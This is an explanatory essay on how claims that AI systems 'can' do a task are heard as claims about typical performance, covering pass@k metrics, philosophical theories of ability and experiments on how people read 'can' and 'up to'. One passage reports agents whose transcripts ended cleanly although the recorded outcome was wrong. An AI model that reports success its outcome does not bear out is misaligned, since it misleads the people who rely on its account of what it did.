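# How claims that AI systems "can do" a task are heard as claims about typical performance

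## What a claim that an AI system can do a task leaves out

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a task, with or without a figure for how often it succeeds. "The model can rebook a flight" includes no such figure, so it is true of a model that rebooked one flight after ninety-nine failures and also of a model that has never failed. An airline deciding whether to let the model change its bookings would need to know how often it succeeds, what kinds of booking the testers tried, what instructions and software they gave the model, and who checked that the booking had really changed.

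The omission of failures is easiest to see in mathematics. Since May 2026, developers and mathematicians have announced AI solutions to several famous open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) treat these as serious advances but note that nobody publishes the failed attempts, which makes the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". For their own test, they fixed a list of 68 problems in advance, all from a collection built around the mathematician Paul Erdős and all open in August 2026. Five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and had to produce a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, settled 3% of the problems, and the other four settled none. Bloom had picked the problems for being hard and interesting, so the 3% does not estimate the success rate on open problems in general. *From Solvers to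 Research* (2026) describes a broader screening of 700 conjectures marked as open, which ended with 13 that the AI had addressed. For eight of those, it had found a solution already in the literature, leaving five that seemed new. All of this evidence supports the claim that "AI can solve open Erdős problems", but a reader could not infer from that claim that the success rates were 3% and 5 in 700.

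The choice of tasks matters as much. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models on 507 simulated business requests, twenty times each. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail requests and 8% of attempts at car insurance requests. A claim that this model "can handle customer requests" leaves out that difference.

Such a claim also leaves out elicitation, the prompts, tools, settings and computing effort that testers use to draw out a model's performance. Much of this is part of the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools, read files and take actions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave the coding model Devstral-2 the same 500 software faults to repair in two different harnesses. It repaired 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other.

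A claim that a system can do a task may leave out who checked the result and how. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a test from its outcome. An agent (a model that acts through software) may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The two often disagree. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts and found that in 81% the agent had changed at least one record and then ended cleanly, so a tester who checked only for a clean ending would have passed them. A proof can also look more complete than it is. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), two or three independent referees read each AI solution, whereas an earlier round had relied on informal discussion. The referees repeatedly found solutions that gave routine steps in meticulous detail but dismissed the hardest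 step as a "standard argument". Sometimes the answer being tested doesn't come from the model at all. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found 26 in which a content filter had stopped the system and the harness (the software that runs the agents) had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### What testers measure, what readers understand and what users get

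A test log can establish what the testers measured. Finding out what readers understand by the published sentence takes experiments on language, and finding out what users get on their own tasks takes observation of users. Arguments about hype tend to conflate these three questions. A laboratory can report its measurement accurately and readers can still expect success every time, while users may get worse results than the test showed, or better ones if the test was unusually hard.

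"Can" may refer to a system's best case, its typical performance or its reliability. The best case is what the system achieves under the most favourable settings or in the best of several attempts. Typical performance is what an ordinary user gets from an ordinary attempt under ordinary settings. Reliability is how consistently the system succeeds when someone repeats the same task or a very similar one.

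Suppose a model successfully rebooks nine flights in ten. Its typical performance is good, but its reliability depends on whether it handles the same request the same way each time. If it fails only on journeys with three connections, the airline can send those to a person and rely on the model for the rest. If the failures follow no pattern, the airline can't tell which requests to send to a person. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability from capability for much the same reason: a modest system can be dependable within its range, while a very capable one can be erratic.

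### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Testers express these ideas with three figures. The most common is pass@1, the share of tasks that a system solves in a single attempt, often averaged over several runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave the estimator for it that later work uses. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for jobs such as customer service, where a system that succeeds only once in several tries fails the other customers.

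Nobody observes these chances directly. Testers run a task n times, count c successes, and work out what would have happened had they drawn only k of those n runs at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these draws, C(n−c, k) contain nothing but failures and C(c, k) contain nothing but successes, which gives the two estimators:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

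pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Testers then average each figure over all the tasks. If a system succeeds in six of ten runs on a task and k is 4, there are 210 ways to draw four runs. One draw contains only failures and fifteen contain only successes, so the estimates are 99.5% for pass@4 and 7.1% for pass^4. At k = 1, both formulas reduce to the success rate, c/n.

A shortcut is to treat the observed success rate, c/n, as the true probability of success, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k for pass@k and (c/n)^k for pass^k. For six successes in ten runs and k = 4, these are 97.4% and 13.0%. Chen and colleagues showed that the shortcut underestimates pass@k on average; it overestimates pass^k. Li and colleagues still used it for pass^20, because the exact formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so distinguishes poorly between weak models. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs scores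 0% under the exact formula and 36% under the shortcut, so two published pass^20 figures are comparable only if both teams used the same method. Both methods also assume that every run starts fresh. If a second attempt finds records that the first altered, it is no longer a repeat of the same task, which is why Li and colleagues reset the database each time.

Two techniques turn several attempts into one answer. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and returns the one that a scoring rule ranks highest. Majority voting samples several lines of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it under the name self-consistency. With both techniques, the user sees only one answer, but generating several costs more than generating one.

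Pass@k is more generous than either, since it assumes a perfect judge. Chen and colleagues describe it as the best of k samples, chosen by someone who already knows the unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. One of their models solved 38% of a set of programming problems with a single sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 78% when the researchers used the tests to choose among them, but only 45% when they chose the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability. A programmer without tests should expect a result closer to 45%.

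Chen and colleagues also chose the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, to suit each value of k. More variety helps when only one of a hundred answers has to be correct, but it hurts when the model gets a single attempt. A pass@1 score and a pass@100 score in the same report may therefore come from different temperature settings.

### Two models with the same score

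Model A succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Model B succeeds every time on half the tasks and 20% of the time on the rest. Both have a pass@1 score of 60%, because Model B's two success rates average to 60%.

If each model gets four attempts, Model A fails all four with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so its pass@4 is 97%. It succeeds in all four with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%. Model B always succeeds on its good half. On the other half, it succeeds at least once 59% of the time and in all four attempts 0.16% of the time. Averaged over both halves, Model B succeeds at least once 80% of the time and in all four attempts 50% of the time.

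| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate by task | 60% on every task | 100% on half, 20% on half |
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@4 | 97% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 13% | 50% |

A press release that quoted pass@4 would show A well ahead, while one that quoted pass^4 would show B ahead by even more. Real models with similar pass@1 scores can also differ in how consistently they succeed. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 scored 58% and 57% on pass@1, but Astra succeeded all twenty times on 231 of the 507 tasks and Kimi-K3 on only 68.

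The difference also shows in the share of tasks that a model solves at least once and fails at least once. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) uses this share as its measure of unreliability. Over four attempts, it is 84% for Model A and 29% for Model B. Rabanser and colleagues instead average (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. On this scale from 0 to 1, A scores 0.04 and B scores 0.68. A buyer would want both this measure and pass^k, because this one gives high scores to consistent failure as well as consistent success. A model that never solved anything would score 1 on it and 0 on pass^k.

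Remedies also affect A and B differently. Retrying raises A's success rate from 60% to 97%, but only for someone who can recognise a wrong answer, and the tidy-looking failures that Li and colleagues counted suggest that this is often hard. Voting works without that ability. If each task has just two possible answers, a large enough vote raises A towards 100%, because A is right more often than wrong on every task. The same vote lowers B to 50%, because B is usually wrong on the half of the tasks where it is weak.

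### What a pass@1 score does describe

A pass@1 score is therefore an average rather than a best case, unless the testers ran the whole test several times and kept only the top result. Terminology in the field is a little loose. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tests, reserves "capability" for success in at least one of three attempts and treats pass@1 as the expected result of a single run. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, count pass@1 among the measures of a model's "ceiling". They seem to be referring to the difficulty of the usual tasks, since a single attempt gives only one result and there is no best one to pick.

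The average score can still be noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most researchers run each task once and call the result pass@1. When Bjarnason's team repeated a whole coding test ten times under fixed settings, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and the setup. An announced gain of two or three points from single runs may therefore be due to chance.

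More runs reduce that error, but even a precise average does not show whether the same tasks fail each time. To show that, testers have to publish results for each task, or report pass^k alongside pass@1. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but passed only 12 of them every time. A single run could not have shown this difference.

Pass@1 describes typical performance only if the test's tasks and settings resemble ordinary use, and there are many ways for them not to. In the business tests of Li and colleagues, the simulated customers are cooperative, keep to one objective and supply missing facts when the agent asks. Plenty of real customers do none of this. Rabanser and colleagues go further, arguing that one accuracy figure from one run in a fixed environment "reveals nothing" about whether an agent would succeed at the same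 task tomorrow or cope with a rephrased instruction. That seems too strong, since a model that solved 90% of a test today is more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that solved 10%. But they are right that measuring any drop in performance requires a different experiment, and theirs reruns each task with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats.

The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it would seem to its users. Kelly and colleagues built their test of elementary questions from seed questions that had each been answered wrongly by at least one of five models in four tries, so scores on it understate how well those models do on easy questions in general. Adamczewski and Bloom give a similar warning about their 3% figure. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in the formal language that the proof checker requires, which many mathematicians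 asking for help would not need.

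## What the word "can" means in theories of ability

Suppose a model attempts one hard problem 100 times, starting fresh each time, and solves it three times. Its pass@1 score on that problem is 3%. Is it true that the model can solve the problem? Philosophers and linguists have argued for decades about the same question about people, mostly using examples from darts, golf and card games. Their theories imply different answers for this model.

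### Possibility and the lucky dart

The standard analysis of "can" is best known from the work of the linguist Angelika Kratzer, beginning in 1977. On this analysis, "can" expresses possibility. Take all the ways things could go, which philosophers call possible worlds, and keep only those that fit the facts that matter in the conversation. Then:

"S can do X" is true if and only if S does X in at least one of the remaining worlds.

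The facts that matter to whether someone "can" do something vary from one conversation to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of Jane, whose bike has been stolen. Jane can ride a bike given her body and training, but she can't given the theft, and a speaker might mean either.

On a pure possibility reading, a model can do a task if success is possible given its weights, prompt and harness. Three attempts succeeded, so the claim is true, and one success in a million would have been enough. This is the natural reading of a best-case claim, and it fits pass@k well, because pass@k approaches 100% as k grows for any task on which the model has any chance of success. It is also a very weak reading. Unless its settings rule out unlikely words, a language model gives some tiny probability to every text up to its length limit, so on this reading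 it can already prove every theorem whose proof fits within that limit.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Anthony Kenny made the best-known objection to the view that ability is only possibility. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime by luck and still not be able to hit it. Whatever happens is possible, so on this view the throw would prove that the player has the ability.

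Kenny's second example uses a pack of cards lying face down. Anyone can pick a card that is either red or black, but nobody can pick a red one or a black one on request. Possibility is different, because if there is a possible world in which the card is red or black, then there is one in which it is red or one in which it is black. The same pattern as in Kenny's example can arise in a benchmark. A model with a 3% chance on each of 100 problems will solve at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%, yet there may be no particular problem that anyone would say it can solve.

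Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) argue in *Agentive Modals* that excluding abnormal worlds would not save the possibility analysis. They imagine a small child, Susie, who hardly ever hits the dartboard but announces that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. "It can happen that I hit the bullseye" would be true, but "I'm able to hit the bullseye" is not clearly true. Excluding abnormal worlds might remove the lucky throw, but it would also remove the worlds in which Susie says "The world is everything that is the case", which is at least as unusual for a small child and which she is perfectly able to do. A model's rare outputs likewise include both lucky successes and things it is able to do but is rarely asked for. For example, it may almost never write a limerick about drainage, but it will do so whenever someone asks.

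### What would happen if someone tried

An older idea, going back to David Hume, is that a person can do something when they would succeed if they tried. This fits Susie's case, since it is far from clear that she would hit the bullseye if she tried. It has trouble with a skilled golfer who tries an easy shot and misses, because we still want to say that the golfer was able to make it.

Mandelkern and colleagues therefore loosen the link between the trying and the result:

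"S can do X" is true if and only if there is some available action A such that, if S tried to do A, S would do X.

The action A need not be X itself. If a gust of wind carried the golfer's ball off course, the golfer was still able to make the shot, because aiming further right would have worked.

Much then depends on which actions count as available. In one example, a falling plane has a hundred buttons on its console, one of which turns on the autopilot while the rest ignite the fuel. Lizzie can press any button, but she doesn't know which one is right. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot and she answers "I can!", they would rightly fault her for it. Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that an action ordinarily counts as available only if the person knows that it is a way to get the result. They also allow a more objective reading, on which a bystander who knows the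 console could truthfully say, "She can, she just has to press the seventh button."

The model's hundred attempts resemble the hundred buttons. Someone with a reliable proof checker has a good action available, which is to run the model 100 times and keep whatever the checker accepts. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, this works about 95% of the time. Someone without a checker can't pick out the right answers. So on this account, the claim that the model can solve the problem may be true for a mathematician with a checker but not for a user without one.

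Mandelkern and colleagues suggest a way to apply a theory about trying to machines. On their account, "This elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds" means that enough normal people could do something, such as loading the elevator and pressing "up", that would make it carry that weight. Applied to AI, this would bring "can" close to typical performance, because "the model can solve this" would mean that enough normal users could get a solution out of it. A result that only the developer's own staff could obtain, with special tools and a large budget, would not make the claim true.

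Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that this theory is still open to an old objection to all such analyses. In the usual example, a man has such a phobia of red candy that nothing could induce him to take one. He would succeed if he tried, but he doesn't seem able to take one. Mandelkern and colleagues reply that taking the candy is not an available action for him. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, add that the best theories of this type take for granted an ability to perform basic actions. They accept this in a theory of what the word means but not in an explanation of what ability is. Kittle's objection is more troubling for capability claims because they depend on what the word means. A model that refuses a request it could easily fulfil raises much the same puzzle as the man with the phobia.

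### Before and after a success

A lucky success also seems to change what we are willing to say about a person's abilities. Boylan (2022), in *Does success entail ability?*, imagines a stranger riding a great wave to the shore and asks what the ride would tell us about the stranger's abilities. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, uses darts to show that our judgments conflict. After a terrible player has hit the bullseye, it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit it on that throw. "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I might" also sounds incoherent, which suggests that even a chance of success rules out "can't". But if the board is divided into a million numbered regions, a player who always hits the board with no control over where is certain to hit one of them, yet "there is a certain point that I can hit on this throw" would be an incredible boast.

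Boylan proposes that some ability claims are neither true nor false beforehand, just as "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" may be neither if a ruler will decide by tossing a coin. A "can" claim is true if some available action settles that the person will succeed, false if every available action settles that they won't, and indeterminate otherwise. After the event, we talk as though the matter had been settled all along.

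On this view, "the model can solve the problem on its next attempt" is neither true nor false, while "the model was able to solve the problem" is true of each of the three successful attempts. A laboratory that has seen one success can therefore truthfully write "was able to". If a journalist changes this to "can", the sentence covers future attempts.

Mandelkern later argued in *Chance, ability, and control* that success does entail ability after all, and that ability does not require control. The evidence comes from judgements about how probable ability claims are. For instance, with a shuffled deck, "there's a 50% chance that she can draw a red card" sounds reasonable, though she has no control over the colour. By the same reasoning, there would be a 3% chance that the model can solve the problem on its next attempt.

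### How much success is enough

*Agents' Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) makes frequency part of the definition of ability. A person has the ability to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate. For things that happen without intention, such as digesting food, Jaster replaces the intention with another trigger to which the behaviour counts as a successful response. For a model, the trigger could be the user's prompt.

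Jaster distinguishes this rate from a track record, the share of actual attempts that succeeded. Three successes in 100 attempts are a track record, which is only rough evidence of the rate. If the attempts are independent, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. More attempts with the same prompt would narrow that interval, but they would not test reworded prompts or failing tools, which may also be among the relevant situations.

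What counts as "high enough" depends on context. A 3% success rate might be plenty for an unsolved mathematical problem if the system can easily make many attempts and a computer can check each proof, but it would be useless for rebooking flights.

Quality matters as well as frequency. Jaster offers a toy formula for the overall success rate:

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

Here R is the proportion of situations in which the person succeeds at all, A is the quality of what they do, and m and n are weights that reflect what the speakers care about. We can measure A in several ways. When comparing two pianists, we may care only about the best performance each can give. For an emergency doctor, we may care about the worst outcome, and for a fund manager, the average. Testers face a similar choice between pass@k, pass^k and pass@1.

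Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, accepts that abilities can be more or less fallible but argues that the share of failed tries is the wrong measure of fallibility. A score has the practical advantage that testers can estimate it, whether or not it captures everything philosophers mean by ability.

### General and specific ability

A tennis player who is miles from any court still has what philosophers call the general ability to serve. A player standing at the line with a racket and ball also has the specific ability, because nothing stands in the way. The distinction explains some apparent contradictions. In an example from Mandelkern and colleagues, I can't break a vase in bubble wrap right now by dropping it, but in general I can break vases like that. Likewise, a model may be able to search the web in general but not in a harness that gives it no web access.

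Most capability claims are about general ability, and such claims can be true despite some failures. Mandelkern and colleagues argue that a general claim is true if the corresponding specific claim holds in "a suitable proportion" of normal situations. For example, "he can make this kind of shot" may be true of basketball star Stephen Curry if he makes half of his difficult three-point shots. Mandelkern and colleagues compare this with "rats carry bubonic plague", which can be true even though few rats do. Such sentences are generic statements, which generalize without giving a quantity, and experimenters have studied how people interpret them.

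The three successes are therefore direct evidence about one problem in one harness, but only weak evidence that the model can solve problems of that kind. The theories compare as follows on the claim about the one problem.

| Account | What makes "can" true | A model that succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility (Kratzer) | Success in at least one relevant possible world | It can solve the problem |
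| Available action (Mandelkern and colleagues) | Trying some available action would bring success | It can for someone who can run it many times and check the answers; not clearly otherwise |
| Settled outcome (Boylan) | Some available action settles that success will follow | Neither true nor false of the next attempt; it "was able to" in the three that succeeded |
| Success rate (Jaster) | Success in enough of the relevant situations | It can if 1% is enough, and can't if the context demands 50% |

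### Capability in machine learning

Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin brought this debate into machine learning in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed by "trying". A 3% success rate in single attempts would not be reliable enough.

Some machine-learning researchers working on training have reached similar definitions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test questions, so no single success or failure can establish or refute it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a task. Below a tiny value, ε, the task counts as impossible for the model. Above a higher value, δ, the model has a stable capability and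 not just "lucky guesses". Tasks in between form the frontier of what the model is learning. A 3% success rate would usually fall in this middle range, which neither "can" nor "can't" describes.

Testers have to make a similar choice whenever they draw a conclusion from a score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only given a theory of what it means to be capable, and that most testers leave their theory unstated. They describe several theories from the testing of people:

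- Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error, so capability is simply average performance. Nearly all AI benchmarks rely on it.
- Item response theory assumes a hidden ability, θ. The probability of a correct answer to question i is σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the question's difficulty, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.
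- Cognitive diagnostic models assume a list of separate skills. A test-taker with the skills that a question needs still gets it wrong with some "slip" probability, and one without them still gets it right with some "guess" probability.
- Bayesian network models also assume separate skills but let some depend on others.

The diagnostic models offer two possible explanations for the three successes. The AI model may lack the skill and guess correctly 3% of the time, or it may have the skill and slip 97% of the time. Which is more plausible depends on the problem. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so 3% suggests that something is misleading the model. On a problem that needs a twenty-page proof, nobody succeeds 3% of the time by guessing, so even one correct proof is good evidence of some skill.

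To show that the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models, the largest with seven billion parameters, on eight simple tasks such as finding rhymes and spotting sarcasm. They used 20 rewordings of each question and analysed the results under all four theories. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks and received a higher ability estimate on one because that task's questions were harder. The two skill-based theories gave different results for social reasoning. The diagnostic model could attribute poor film recommendations only to poor social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge, which could explain some of the errors, so it gave much higher scores for social reasoning.

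Accuracy on the original questions was also up to 15 percentage points higher or lower than average accuracy across the rewordings. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one with the original wording but lower with the rewordings.

These models are far weaker than current ones, so the effects may differ in size for current models. Jo and Wilson also chose the map from tasks to skills themselves, and a different map would have given different skill scores. That supports their point, since the same answers led to different conclusions about what the models could do. But they kept the sampling settings constant and did not use best-of-n selection, so their experiment did not measure the gap between best-case and typical performance.

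### From "can" to "usually does"

Readers also infer more than a speaker states. The philosopher Paul Grice explained many such inferences by the assumption that speakers are cooperative and give the relevant information they have. Suppose a developer writes, "Our model can rebook flights." A reader may reason that the developer must have tested the model, and that a cooperative developer would have mentioned frequent failures because they would matter to customers. Since the developer mentioned none, the reader may conclude that the model usually succeeds.

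The same assumption can lead to the opposite conclusion. "Our model rebooks flights" would have been just as short and would have claimed more, so a reader may infer that a developer who wrote "can rebook" wasn't confident enough to write "rebooks". People reason similarly when they hear "some of the guests have left" and conclude that not all of them have.

Both inferences can fail. The inference to "usually does" fails if the reader suspects that the company would rather not mention failures, or if nobody has measured how often they happen. The inference from "can" to doubt fails if "can" was just the natural word, as in an answer to "What can it do?" Nobody takes a notice that an elevator can carry three thousand pounds as a hint that it sometimes fails to. People know that elevators have to be dependable, and they may expect the same of other machines, whereas they expect a basketball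 player to miss sometimes.

The meaning of "can" does not seem to include "usually". Mandelkern and colleagues observe that a speaker can often say a golfer is able to make a shot, "though if he tries, he of course might miss". "The model can solve this problem, though it usually fails" sounds acceptable for the same reason, so a developer could add a few words to keep readers from inferring that the model usually succeeds.

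The word "can" therefore has legitimate readings that require only one success, a workable way for the user to get the result, or frequent success. But the theories rest largely on philosophers' own judgements about example sentences, which cannot establish which reading a newspaper reader or a customer will adopt.

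## Experiments on how people hear "can", "up to" and general statements

Psychologists have studied what people mean by "can" by asking about laptop batteries, shrinking jeans and rising seas. Karl Halvor Teigen and colleagues did much of this work. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, describes an early study of how people explain risks in conversation. People always mentioned how bad the outcome would be, but mentioned its probability or frequency in fewer than 15% of cases. Their favourite word was "can". For example, they said mountain climbing is risky because "you can fall and be killed". Psychologists had long asked people to translate words such as "likely" into percentages, but they had not included "can".

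### The longest-lasting battery

Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, gave people a range of outcomes and asked them to complete a sentence about it. In one example, laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Participants typically wrote that a battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but that it "can" last 3.5. Four experiments showed this pattern, for both welcome and unwelcome outcomes. Participants most often qualified "will" with "at least" or "about", and "can" with "up to".

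In a fifth experiment, participants took "can" to mean "possible", but they still thought the outcomes it described were probable. Teigen and Filkuková see a potential paradox in this, because speakers use "can" for the highest outcome, which is usually rare, while listeners conclude that it will probably happen.

Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, studied the closely related word "possible". They showed 50 online participants charts of battery life, weight loss on a diet and shrinkage of jeans. Depending on the product, between 73% and 77% of participants completed "It is possible that..." with the highest value on the chart. In earlier experiments with such charts, only 5% to 10% of the batteries reached the highest value. Another group, 43 Norwegian psychology students, estimated the probability a speaker would have in mind when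 saying "It is possible that the laptop battery will last 3 hours", and their average answer was 53%.

The speakers and listeners in that comparison were different people, but the gap also appears within one person. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier experiment on sea levels. Participants saw a range of projections and chose a rise of 45 cm as "possible", although it made up only 10% of the distribution. They then put the chance of that rise at 50%.

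Teigen found an even clearer contradiction in a class of students who were asked about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. 80% of the students completed "In this lottery, it is possible to win..." with $1,000. They then smiled and gave the same answer for "it is almost impossible to win...".

In one of their 2023 experiments, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen found that only a minority of people read predictions as limits rather than exact values, and that this reading was not associated with higher probability estimates. They tested this because a high estimate would not be a mistake if "the battery can last 3.5 hours" meant that it can last *up to* 3.5 hours, since the sentence would then cover every battery in the sample.

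Listeners also seem partly aware that speakers tend to name values near the top of a range. Teigen, Juanchich and Filkuková (2014) found this in *Verbal Probabilities*, where participants inferred a whole range of outcomes from a single phrase. This awareness should protect readers somewhat, since anyone who recognises 3.5 hours as the maximum can expect less from an ordinary battery.

Which end of a range counts as the top depends on what people care about. In the 2014 experiments, most participants named the highest rent a flat could fetch when speaking to someone thinking of letting it, and the lowest when speaking to someone looking for a flat. Similarly, after the same test of an AI system, a salesperson could write that it "can finish in two minutes" and a cautious engineer that it "can take an hour". Both statements would be true, but a customer couldn't learn from either how long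 the job usually takes.

The preference for extreme values is fairly robust. Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found it in five experiments on global warming, sea levels and other climate-related forecasts. It appeared in both Norwegian and English, and with "could", "may" and "possible" as well as "can". People with better number skills show it just as strongly, so it doesn't seem to come from trouble with charts.

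### Overestimates without "can"

All these participants had to complete a sentence that somebody else had begun. To find out what people would say if they could choose their own words, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen gave 114 British participants a chart and a sentence with two gaps: "It is... that the battery in a Comfor computer will last for... hours". The participants chose both the expression of probability and the number of hours, although the grammar of the sentence ruled out "can".

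Given this freedom, most people predicted the middle value, which was also the most common one. Only 15% of their statements concerned extreme values. People therefore seem to favour the maximum because of particular expressions, including "can" and "possible", rather than a general preference for extremes. However, participants still overestimated how likely their chosen outcome was, so the overestimate that Teigen and Filkuková found should not be attributed entirely to "can".

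The overestimate matters more when the number is a maximum. Most batteries in these charts last about 2.5 hours, so someone who is too confident of getting 2.5 hours will usually get close to that, while someone equally confident of getting 3.5 hours will nearly always get less. A developer could therefore help by publishing an average instead of a maximum, even if readers treat the average as more certain than it is.

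Further experiments in the same series suggest why speakers may resist doing so. Participants rated extreme and middle predictions as equally correct, but thought the middle ones were more useful and the extreme ones more interesting.

### Benefits and side effects

Filkuková and Teigen (2012), in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, ran five experiments on claims about the benefits and harms that products, including cosmetics and drugs, can have. Participants estimated how many users would experience each effect. They thought a harmful side effect that "can" occur was more common than an intended benefit that "can" occur.

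This complicates the idea that people hear "can" as "usually does". Participants judged pleasant and unpleasant side effects to be closer in frequency, so people seem to discount the promised benefit in particular, rather than good news from a seller in general. Perhaps "can remove wrinkles" makes readers doubt a cream because the company did not write "removes", whereas "can" appears in leaflets for both rare and common side effects.

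Participants still generally found a claim that a product "can" have a benefit more persuasive than the corresponding numerical frequency. For harms, "can" put them off less than the corresponding statistics did. Both effects favour the seller. They also mean that a claim's effect depends on more than how often readers think the result occurs. A person may suspect that a cream works for only some users, yet find "can reduce wrinkles" more attractive than a percentage.

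An experiment about migraine suggests how "can" might come to be heard as a claim about typical performance. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes how participants advised a patient on whether to try a new treatment. Nearly all recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. Of those who received only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. "Some possibility" directs attention to the treatment working, while "quite uncertain" directs it to the treatment failing. The experiment didn't test "can", but the word presumably directs attention to success, as "some possibility" does.

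Positive wording also affects whose forecast people judge to be right afterwards. In another of Teigen's experiments, one forecaster called it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and a second said this was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. A separate group was told that the price had reached $20, and two-thirds of them judged the *first* forecaster more right. Someone who says that an AI system can do a task may likewise be judged right after a single success, however low a success rate they had in mind.

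### "Up to 47%"

People naturally pair "can" with "up to". The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, commissioned a test of whether "up to" makes readers more cautious, using a real advertisement for replacement windows. *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim* (Hastak and Murphy, 2012) reports the results.

Interviewers approached homeowners in shopping malls in five US cities and showed each of them one of three versions of a window advertisement. The first claimed that the windows were "PROVEN TO SAVE UP TO 47% ON YOUR HEATING AND COOLING BILLS!" The second omitted "UP TO". The third restored it and added a box at the bottom stating that the average owner saves about 25%. The interviewers took the advertisement away before asking questions. The percentages below refer to the 344 of 360 people who could identify the product.

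| | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%", with the 25% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled a saving of 47%, without "up to" | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Recalled a saving of "up to 47%" | 26.3% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Took the advertisement to imply that half or more of users would save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Personally believed that half or more would | 43.0% | 45.2% | 42.6% |
| Personally believed that all or almost all would | 26.3% | 23.5% | 13.0% |
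| Average estimate of a typical user's saving | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

Among people who saw "up to 47%", almost half thought the advertisement implied that at least half of users would save about that much. This understates how common the reading was, because the percentages in the table count everyone, while interviewers asked the question only of people who had just mentioned the 47% figure, with or without "up to". Among the people who answered, the share was roughly 60% to 70% in each group.

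Removing "up to" made almost no difference to these beliefs, possibly because many readers never took in the words. Those who saw them, answering from memory, were more likely to recall a flat 47% than "up to 47%". Still, the share who recalled a flat 47% was 13 percentage points lower among readers who saw "up to" than among those who saw the version without it, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

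Alternatively, readers may treat any figure in an advertisement as a maximum. Nearly 9% of those who saw the claim without "up to" recalled it as "up to 47%". The average estimate of the saving among everyone who saw that version was 38%, well below the advertised 47%. If readers already discount an advertiser's number, "up to" only adds what they had assumed.

The study was also too small to detect a modest effect. With about 115 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 13 percentage points. "Up to" may have raised or lowered by several points the share of people who believed that half or more of users would save 47%, and the researchers would not have been able to tell.

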